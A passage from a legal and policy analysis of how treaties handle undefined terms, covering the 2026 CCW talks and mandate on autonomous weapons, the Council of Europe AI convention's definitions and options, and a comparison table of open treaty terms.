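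The purpose test is the better way to handle an undefined term. A lawyer can apply it to an organism that did not exist in 1972, and the review conferences, which are open to every party, confirmed by consensus that it covered such organisms. The reading of the test ban depends on speeches by a few governments in 1995 and on later assurances, which a successor government can reinterpret without consulting anyone. But the test ban is easier to verify, because seismic stations in other countries record any explosion above about 500 tons, whatever its purpose. Inspectors have to infer the purpose of a flask of anthrax from quantities, equipment and secrecy, and a purpose test for AI would have the same problem.

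## Autonomous weapons: talks under an existing framework treaty

In September 2026, after twelve years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon. They adopted a test based on what a weapon can do and rejected one based on what it is designed for, which would have resembled the test for biological weapons. Eleven weeks later, some of them refused to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

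An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. A person activates it, and sensor readings then determine what it hits, when and where. Limits on these weapons probably have the longest diplomatic history of any proposed AI red line.

### An umbrella treaty with separate protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention itself contains only general provisions on scope, membership and amendment, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols annexed to it. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two protocols, so obligations vary among the 128 parties. The three original protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on clearing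 unexploded munitions in 2003.

The parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used this rule to block proposals for a binding instrument. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus.

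The blinding-laser protocol is a good example of the system succeeding. It prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision can read a sign at 20 feet that someone with normal sight can read at 200. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by a legitimate use of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment.

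A military lawyer could apply this definition from the day the protocol took effect. It is also narrow, so a laser that dazzles soldiers for a minute remains legal. The United States had opposed a ban and changed its policy only weeks before the conference adopted the protocol. The wording let US forces keep the range-finders and target markers they already used. The precise definition made the deal easier because military powers could see what they would not have to give up.

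### Rival definitions

The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held the first talks in 2014, and turned them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party can attend. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. These confirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to such weapons and that humans cannot hand over responsibility to machines, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the American military academy West Point.

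The proposed definitions varied widely in scope. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long counted as autonomous any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which includes air-defence guns that navies have used for decades. A Chinese paper of 2018 listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns in ways its users do not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a government could support banning it without losing anything.

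Delegations also argued over the word "lethal" in the group's title. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that most states wanted to delete it, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Keeping the word might exclude weapons built to destroy radars or vehicles from the rules, even though people may be near the radar or inside the vehicle.

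The delegations had no agreed definition, so they worked on a "working characterisation", which describes the subject well enough for discussion and leaves every government free to reopen it later. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in a December 2025 draft, described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to the draft, the parties agreed to this wording only provisionally, and no part of the text would have consensus until the whole text did.

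### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The British disarmament group Article 36 began circulating the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It soon became the main slogan of the campaign for a treaty, partly because few governments wanted to argue against it. "Meaningful" is vague, and "control" is ambiguous because it could require a person to approve each strike, or only to watch and be able to abort. It could even be enough for a commander to choose the area, time limit and type of target before launch, with no further involvement.

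The United States has consistently opposed the phrase. Its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch without controlling the weapon afterwards. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from a disarmament group monitoring the talks, the American delegation replied in 2025 that states do not interpret these phrases in the same way. It argued that treating them as a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations.

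This was an explicit objection to constructive ambiguity, and it was partly fair. The United States preferred to spell out what existing law requires, along with practical measures to help armies comply. That would have been clearer, but it would also have avoided any new standard of control.

By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment" and no longer included "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". Read strictly, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. The American delegation, which had opposed the earlier phrases, praised the paragraphs explaining the new one. Its statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting that prepared the convention's 2026 review conference.

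### What the 2026 text leaves open

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. It officially did so on Friday 4 September 2026, though it was already Saturday because the chair had stopped the clock. The report contains a "set of elements of an instrument", which the group's 2023 mandate required it to formulate "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The text is therefore structured like a treaty, with prohibitions, regulations, rules on accountability and a description of the weapons, but it is not binding.

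The characterisation is in paragraph 25. A few hours before the group adopted it, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which it rests, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, and that a weapon's design purpose and primary function do not matter. On his reading, a gun that its crew normally aims by hand is covered if it also has a fully automatic mode. Under the laser protocol, by contrast, a laser that can blind is legal if it was not designed to.

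A capability test spares inspectors from guessing at intentions, but a software update could give an existing drone the ability to choose targets with no visible change to the drone. The group did not agree on when a state must conduct a legal review of a modified system, and the United States identified this as unfinished work.

At the same session, Türkiye gave a looser reading of paragraph 25 as a whole, calling it "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings". On that reading, a government that accepted the report can still propose a narrower test, including one based on design, in any later negotiation.

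The second open phrase in paragraph 25 is "specific group of targets". A system falls outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or the group. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that personnel have identified. Six tanks parked behind a farmhouse would also clearly be a group. A weapon remains covered if it is told to attack a class of objects, such as any tank in the province, and selects its own targets within that class. The phrase is less clear when a commander orders a drone to destroy the tanks of one brigade, wherever they have dispersed. The commander has identified a formation, as in the chair's example, but the drone would still have to work out which tanks belong to it.

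Delegations argued hard over such details. On 1 September, one delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement" to this exclusion, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that what matters is who determined the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision.

"Control and human judgment", in paragraph 36, supports the widest range of readings:

- Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the text affirms the need for substantial human control and called this the decisive point, as Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), a Swiss news report, relates.
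- Türkiye said the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- Russia said that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control.

Paragraph 36 also lists components of control, which narrows the range somewhat. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the draft included oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether an attack is legal. This still allows anything from approval of every strike to a general order given hours earlier.

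The ambiguity is subtlest in the verbs. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records in den Bosch explaining why he deleted a whole paragraph that day. Some delegations rejected the word "shall", which implies treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Elsewhere the text uses "must". Türkiye declared that it understood "must" only as a reference to obligations each state already has under the treaties it has joined, and not as evidence of customary law that would bind every state. A government that wants new rules can still read "must" as a first draft of them.

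### What the drafters removed

When the delegations could not agree on wording, they usually cut it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

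Some of these words were hard to define. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, a delegate pointed out that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and suggested asking whether a system is predictable and explainable *enough* to inform human judgment. But "design" and "development" are fairly clear terms, so a government that wants them removed is more likely to object to rules for its laboratories and arms manufacturers than to be confused about their meaning.

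According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland warned on 3 September that any further deletion or dilution could jeopardize the whole package. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. ICRC (2026) also wants any binding instrument to ban weapons that target people directly, but the text has no such ban. States therefore agreed in September both to keep some terms open and to leave some provisions out.

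### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its membership. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states backed the call. The Assembly had already adopted a resolution on these weapons in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, but it only arranged a meeting to discuss them. Neither resolution could give the CCW's parties a mandate.

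The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, by the Afghan outlet Khaama Press and based partly on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposed approach.

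The opponents behaved differently. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays the *Guardian*'s account. Diplomats said that Russia obstructed the talks from the first day and did not act in good faith, while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept but would not commit to a binding one. The report is inconsistent about Europe. It counts European states among those open to a protocol, then lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules. France, however, had told the preparatory committee in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate.

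The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, with a compromise that depended on the choice of verb. According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Other accounts give the verb as "elaborate". The difference may come only from translation, since the French *élaborer* can mean either.

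"Elaborate" would be the more useful ambiguity for supporters of a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which negotiated a binding treaty that the Assembly adopted in 2024. Supporters can therefore claim that the UN negotiates treaties by "elaborating" instruments, and opponents can answer that they deliberately struck out "negotiate".

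Under the new mandate, the expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. In 2028 it is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a protocol, according to a second Anews report. The drafters thus left open both the meaning of particular terms and the legal force of the whole text, and assigned the question of legal force to the expert group, which decides by consensus.

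### A significant achievement or a missed opportunity

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. She said the path to one is "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called this a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from technology, complained that states had only agreed to keep talking, for the fourteenth year in a row.

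These judgments differ mainly in what they compare the outcome with. It is some progress on the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to develop elements without prejudging their nature. The group must now produce an instrument and recommend its nature by a fixed date. But the conference gave up almost everything that mattered in the seven states' proposal, because the governments that refused to negotiate in 2026 can refuse a binding protocol in 2028 by the same means. The critics seem closer to the truth about the likely result, though Nakamitsu is right that nobody has ruled out a treaty.

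Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the interim. Whatever weapon they use, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander can therefore commit a war crime with an autonomous weapon today, even though states have not agreed on a definition of such weapons. No treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so states may keep building and fielding them. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a given attack.

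### Whether undefined terms were the obstacle

Two predictions from the autumn of 2025 bear on this question. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Singapore research institute, Liu (2025) identified the definition of the weapons and the means of ensuring human control as key disagreements, and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, put more weight on politics. It thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto the move to negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

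The group reached consensus on a characterisation and on human control, but the veto still followed. Liu had doubted that negotiations would begin before 2027 even if the group agreed. If the missing definition had been the main obstacle, the September agreement should have made a mandate much easier to obtain. Russia, the most determined opponent, did not cite definitions. A week after accepting the text, it told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and that autonomous weapons have large advantages, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. Russia was objecting to having any new rule, and better wording would not remove that objection.

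But this is an imperfect test, because the delegations agreed on the terms knowing that the text would bind no one. On 3 September, Portugal reminded the room that they were not negotiating a treaty and concluded that there was "added room for flexibility". France also stressed that the text was not a treaty. Several governments might have fought much harder over "is capable of" if the phrase had decided which of their weapons were illegal. The September agreement therefore shows that states can agree on open terms when little depends on them. The outcome in November shows that such an agreement was not enough to start a negotiation, but neither event shows that definitions would cause no trouble in a real one.

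The consensus rule may partly explain the lack of agreement, because it gives every party a veto. If nearly all of the roughly 100 supporters are parties, they would comfortably exceed two thirds of the 128 parties. But the rule doesn't explain why a party would want to use its veto. The parties adopted the laser protocol under the same rule, and the Montreal Protocol's original voting rule also let the largest consumers of CFCs block a change.

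Military interest explains more. Blinding lasers were marginal to the plans of the major armies in 1995, and the protocol did not ban the lasers they valued. Autonomous weapons are now close to the centre of those plans, and autonomous capabilities have reportedly been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A state could let others conclude a protocol and then not join it. Russia and the United States stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which other governments concluded outside the CCW. But they may still prefer that no protocol on autonomous weapons exists, because one would stigmatise the weapons and might in time support a claim that customary law forbids them. India warned the preparatory committee against stigmatising new technologies, and Türkiye made its statement about "must" to try to prevent such a claim.

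General obstruction, unrelated to the meaning of "autonomous", also played a part. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes earlier CCW meetings at which states refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers. In November, procedural disputes stopped the conference from reviewing even the convention and its existing protocols, most of which have been in force for decades. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several non-member states from the negotiations.

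Supporters of a treaty could take the text to the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks, because the convention includes the military powers. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could have strict definitions, but Russia and the United States might not sign it. The expert group's recommendation in 2028 will be a better test of whether undefined terms are an obstacle, because delegations will then have to say whether they can accept the same phrases as law.

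## The Council of Europe AI convention: what it defines and what it leaves open

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention avoided a long argument about what they were regulating by borrowing a definition that other governments had already agreed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. It is a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the first binding international treaty devoted to AI.

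Article 2 of the convention defines its central term, "artificial intelligence system", although people often say the convention left its definitions vague. The convention leaves more open what governments must do about private companies, how strict their measures must be, and who decides that a use of AI is unacceptable.

### The definition borrowed from the OECD

Article 2 of the convention's certified text (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, "may influence physical or virtual environments". The article adds that systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

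The wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which revised its definition on 8 November 2023, four months before the treaty's drafters finished. The two versions are nearly identical, though outputs "can" influence environments in the OECD's and "may" in the convention's, a change with no obvious legal effect. In the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters say they chose the OECD text for its quality and to harmonise the terms used in different AI rules. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition.

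The word "infers" separates AI from software that only carries out rules written by people. A benefits office uses AI if it trains a model on old cases to estimate which claimants are likely to commit fraud, but not if it calculates payments with a fixed formula. It is debatable whether a simple statistical formula fitted to data infers anything. But the definition is more general than vague, like "gases" in the Geneva Protocol, because it names no technique and so would also cover systems built with methods that nobody has invented yet.

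According to the explanatory report, states may make the definition more precise in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". A parliament could publish a test for borderline statistical tools, for example, but could not exempt machine-learning models used for credit scoring. For more detail, the *AI Systems* section of a Council of Europe handbook refers officials to the OECD's explanatory memorandum and to guidelines from the European Commission.

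The English text uses "machine-based system", while the equally authentic French text uses "système automatisé" (automated system). Both texts require the system to make inferences, so the mismatch probably matters very little, unlike the one in Resolution 242.

### Terms that each party interprets for itself

The drafters were less exact about the terms that determine what a government must do.

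| Term | What depends on it | Who gives it a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Activities within the lifecycle" of a system | Which stages of a system's existence the treaty covers | Nobody in particular; the drafters gave eight examples, from design to retirement, and deliberately made no full list |
| "Democratic institutions and processes" | What parties must protect from misuse of AI | Nobody in particular; the drafters concede that no agreed definition exists, and list features common to democracies |
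| "Significantly" affecting human rights | Whether people get information about a system, and procedural safeguards | Each party |
| "Substantially informed" by an AI system | Whether people get enough information to contest a decision | Each party |
| "Incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Whether a party must consider a ban | Each party |

Suppose an official reads an AI-generated risk score before refusing someone a benefit. One government might say the score substantially informed the decision because the official consulted it. Another might say this only if the official followed the score without checking anything else. Under the second reading, fewer claimants could demand the information they need to challenge a refusal.

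These terms are vague, and the drafters left each party to decide what they cover. A party's interpretation must still be consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The explanatory report states on its first page that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) treats the report as a supplementary aid or as part of the context for interpreting the treaty.

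### The choice over private companies

Article 3(1)(a) requires every party to apply the convention to AI activities of its public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. It therefore covers a company that runs a welfare system under a government contract.

For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. A party can do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

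The drafters explain that the obligation is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, since administrative and voluntary measures can also satisfy it. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice. The first option also allows national variation, because the principles are broad.

This clause sets out the disagreement as two options and makes each party choose between them publicly. That is not constructive ambiguity in the usual sense, because no government had to pretend that it agreed with the others. The Council of Europe's minorities convention had a similar result, since governments filed declarations about which groups they would protect, although the treaty text did not call for such declarations.

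### How the choice entered the text

In a feasibility study of December 2020, a Council of Europe committee proposed a framework convention as one option. It reasoned that detailed rules for AI might be premature, that states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework, and that rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. A second committee negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024. Eleven non-member states, the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part.

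Stoyanova has compared the published drafts. The first, from June 2022, and a revision published in February 2023 applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. They had categories for an AI "provider", an AI "user" and an AI "subject", meaning a person affected by a system. Subjects had specific rights, including a right to human review. The July 2023 draft removed most of these rights and the direct coverage of private actors, and the final text did not restore them.

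For example, the July 2023 draft included a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, along with a possible option of talking to a human instead. The final Article 15 omits that option and says that each party "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified when they are dealing with a machine.

That December the committee published another draft, Council of Europe (2023), with a warning that delegations still had scrutiny reservations on all its provisions. The committee finished in March 2024.

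Civil society groups blamed non-member states, particularly the United States, for diluting the safeguards and for shutting the groups out of the drafting sessions. They may well be right, but we can't confirm it from the public record. The sessions were confidential, and the states' positions are not public, except for some governments' comments on the first draft, which the watchdog group Statewatch compiled and published. Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory documents, and it refused in April 2025.

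The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended the secrecy by arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The practice dates back to at least 1965, when the Council of Europe rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory work on its treaties. The Council issues explanatory reports instead. Secrecy probably made compromise easier, but it deprives later interpreters of evidence about what the negotiators meant by terms such as "other appropriate measures".

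### What the EU, Norway and Ukraine declared

By October 2026, three signatories had declared what they would do about private actors, according to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Norway took the first option in a one-sentence declaration when it signed in September 2024. The EU took the same option when it ratified in May 2026, but specified that it will implement its AI Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Other EU law may contribute. The convention therefore does not require the EU to pass a new law, though it could limit how far the EU can later weaken the AI Act. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision for the EU's governments to approve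 the treaty and the declarations together.

Ukraine took the second option when it signed in May 2025. It promised "other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's object and purpose but did not name any. This seems to satisfy Article 3(1)(b), which requires a party to pick an option but not to list its laws.

A recruitment agency that screens job applicants with AI would therefore have different duties in Warsaw and in Kyiv. The Polish agency falls under the AI Act. For the Ukrainian agency, the government could pass a law, issue guidance or endorse an industry code, and could argue that any of these was appropriate. The drafters expect parties that choose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approaches over time, and Ukraine, as a candidate for EU membership, has a strong reason to move towards the EU's rules. But parties can amend their declarations, so a party that applies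 the convention's obligations to private actors could also switch to other measures.

### Security, defence and research

Article 3 also limits the treaty's scope in three areas.

The convention does not cover national defence at all. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. They took the convention's wording on defence from that statute.

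Each party may decide not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered as long as national security is not at stake. For example, the convention applies when border officers use face recognition to check passports, but it need not apply when an intelligence service uses the same software to find a foreign agent. The convention does not define national security, and no institution can overrule a government that invokes it too freely.

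The research exclusion covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention as well. Whether the exclusion covers a laboratory that is still training a model therefore depends on its tests. A trial on the public clearly has the potential to interfere, but this is less clear for an internal experiment that becomes dangerous only if something goes wrong.

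The convention's exclusions would mostly cover an AI red line on cyberattacks or weapons when a state's own forces were involved, so the convention is a limited model for the hardest cases.

### How much each government must do

Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. This resembles the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk categories, but the convention has no categories. Each party assesses the risks and balances the competing interests itself.

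Many articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are sufficient can keep them. The drafters list guidance, court decisions and industry agreements among the acceptable measures. They also state that the convention creates no new human rights.

The convention's duties vary in strength with their wording. Parties must take measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations (Article 4). They need only take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions (Article 5). They must "promote" the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate" (Article 12), and are "called upon" to enable supervised testing environments (Article 13).

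Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk categories reflects the treaty's abstraction and does not weaken its obligations. She is right that a general duty can be demanding, since a duty to ensure consistency with human rights can cover uses of AI that no list mentions. But someone has to apply an abstract duty to particular cases, and for now that is mostly the government bound by it.

### Why Article 16(4) is not a red line

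Article 16(4) is the convention's only provision on bans. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

A government first decides whether it considers a use incompatible. If it does, it must assess whether to ban the use, suspend it or take another measure. The explanatory report confirms that both decisions are the government's to make. It advises governments to consider bans only where a use poses an unacceptable risk, to check whether they could reduce the risk in another way, and to review any ban so they can reverse it if safeguards improve. It also recommends public consultation.

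A red line would prohibit the same conduct for every party, but Article 16(4) does not name or prohibit any conduct. One party could ban live face recognition in public streets while another installs it in every station, and neither would breach the article. A government that never concludes that any use is incompatible has no duty to assess a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention also leaves a good deal to each state's judgment, but there states judge whether a particular stock of germs falls under a ban that all the parties have accepted.

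Article 16(4) has some value, because a government that publicly called a use of AI incompatible with human rights and then did nothing would have trouble defending itself. The drafters say the risks of such uses could be excessive without measures to prohibit, limit or otherwise regulate them, which suggests that they expected governments to act. The article also gives domestic campaigners a treaty provision to cite. If the parties reported their national bans to one another, they might find enough overlap to negotiate a common one, but the article does not require them to try.

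### Who could close the openings

The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, which will exist only once the treaty is in force. It will have no fixed meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. That committee consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, so non-members such as Japan and the United States have no vote in it.

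The Conference may make "specific recommendations" about interpretation. According to the explanatory report, it could suggest meanings for legal terms in the treaty. These recommendations would not be legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith as an expression of their joint opinion. A recommendation that expressed the agreement of all the parties might also count as a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

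The convention does not specify what vote is needed to adopt a recommendation. The Conference has to settle this in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. The drafters define consensus as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote. The climate convention also requires consensus on rules of procedure, and its parties still have no rule on voting. The AI convention does not specify what happens if its parties miss the deadline.

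Amending the text is much harder than recommending an interpretation. A party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference can propose an amendment, and the Conference gives an opinion on proposals it did not make. The Committee of Ministers may then approve the amendment, which takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it, so a single party can block it. This unanimity rule is a little odd, because the drafters meant the procedure for relatively minor procedural and technical changes. They justify the rule as ensuring equal participation and keeping the text uniform.

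The convention's drafters expected major changes to come through protocols. The preamble mentions "further instruments" on specific issues, as one would expect in a framework convention, but no article sets out how to propose or adopt one, and the convention sets no topics or deadlines. An early Council of Europe draft had foreseen "binding or non-binding instruments" for AI in specific sectors. The final preamble dropped both adjectives and the mention of sectors. A separate protocol on prohibited uses could bind only the states that ratified it, so it would be easier to conclude than an amendment.

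No court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. Under Article 29, parties must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference. The European Court of Human Rights might still help clarify the convention's terms. It often refers to other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to influence human rights law in this way. But the court's judgments bind only European states.

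### Signatures and ratifications

The convention was not in force on 23 October 2026, when the Dutch register showed 21 signatories and one ratification. The register's change log, also in the Treaty Database, dates that ratification to 2026. The convention therefore could not have taken effect in 2025, although some websites report that it did.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Albania was the latest, in June 2026. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed as non-members. The remaining signatory is the EU, and none of its 27 member states has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

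The European Parliament approved the convention in March 2026. *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*, a Portuguese news report from dnoticias.pt, gives the vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify. The convention will enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January, the date would be 1 May.

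Until then, the signatories have no duty to carry out the convention, but they must not defeat its object and purpose. Their existing human rights obligations and domestic laws still apply to AI. Countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China and India, can join only after the convention is in force, and only if they receive an invitation to which every party consents.

### Whether the openings were worth it

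Critics argue that the treaty leaves so much open that it is nearly empty. A party can rely on voluntary measures for private companies, exclude its intelligence services, keep its existing laws and decide that no use of AI should be banned. Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. Villalobos and Maas recommend that an AI convention combine a wide scope with specific obligations, but the treaty has the wide scope and few of the obligations.

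The convention imposes enough duties on governments that calling it "nearly empty" is too strong. Every party must apply it to public authorities and cannot choose other measures instead. Governments must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI, at least where their international obligations already require remedies. They must also set up independent oversight, report to the Conference within two years of joining, and let people complain to a competent authority. The convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit what they undertake on behalf of their constituent states. For someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a government computer, these duties could matter more than the missing rules for companies.

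Defenders reply that leaving these points open brought in states from outside Europe, which is partly true. Of the eleven non-members that negotiated the convention, five have signed, including the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Flexibility also appealed to governments within Europe. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each state's legal system, according to Meta.mk, a Macedonian news site.

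But the feasibility study had predicted that states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework convention, and signatures do not establish that. So far the EU has ratified the treaty, but no state has. The EU needed the flexibility least, because it already had a detailed statute that applies to companies. The public record also does not show which points the non-European governments insisted on leaving open. Japan might have signed a treaty that covered companies directly, or it might have left the talks.

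The openings will also be hard to close later. A state that joins because Article 3(1)(b) lets it regulate companies lightly can then block any amendment that would remove that choice. The other parties could adopt a stricter protocol among themselves, but it would not bind the state whose companies they were most worried about unless that state joined.

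## When open terms gained a meaning and when they did not

An open term gained an agreed meaning after two and a half years under the ozone convention and after 68 years under the whaling convention. Some open terms still have none. The table gives the year in which states adopted each term or, for autonomous weapons, began to discuss it.

| Open term | Objective or prohibition | Who could define it | Decision rule | Time to a first agreed meaning | Interim rule |
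|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" interference with the climate, 1992 | Objective | Conference of the Parties | Consensus | 18 years 7 months | Weak duties for each party, such as reporting emissions |
| "Appropriate measures" for the ozone layer, 1985 | General duty | A conference called to adopt a protocol | Each state chose whether to join | 2 years 6 months | A non-binding request to limit CFC emissions |
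| "Essential" uses of CFCs, 1992 | Exception to a prohibition | The parties' meeting | A joint decision of the parties | Criteria agreed before the ban began | The ban applies |
| Germs with "no justification" for peaceful purposes, 1972 | Prohibition | Review conferences | Consensus | 8 years to the first shared understanding | Each state applies the purpose test |
| "Nuclear explosion", 1996 | Prohibition | No one until the treaty takes effect | None yet | No formal definition after 30 years | Moratoria, and a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
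| "Autonomous weapon", 2014 | Possible prohibition | Expert group | Consensus | 12 years, in a non-binding text | Existing humanitarian law |
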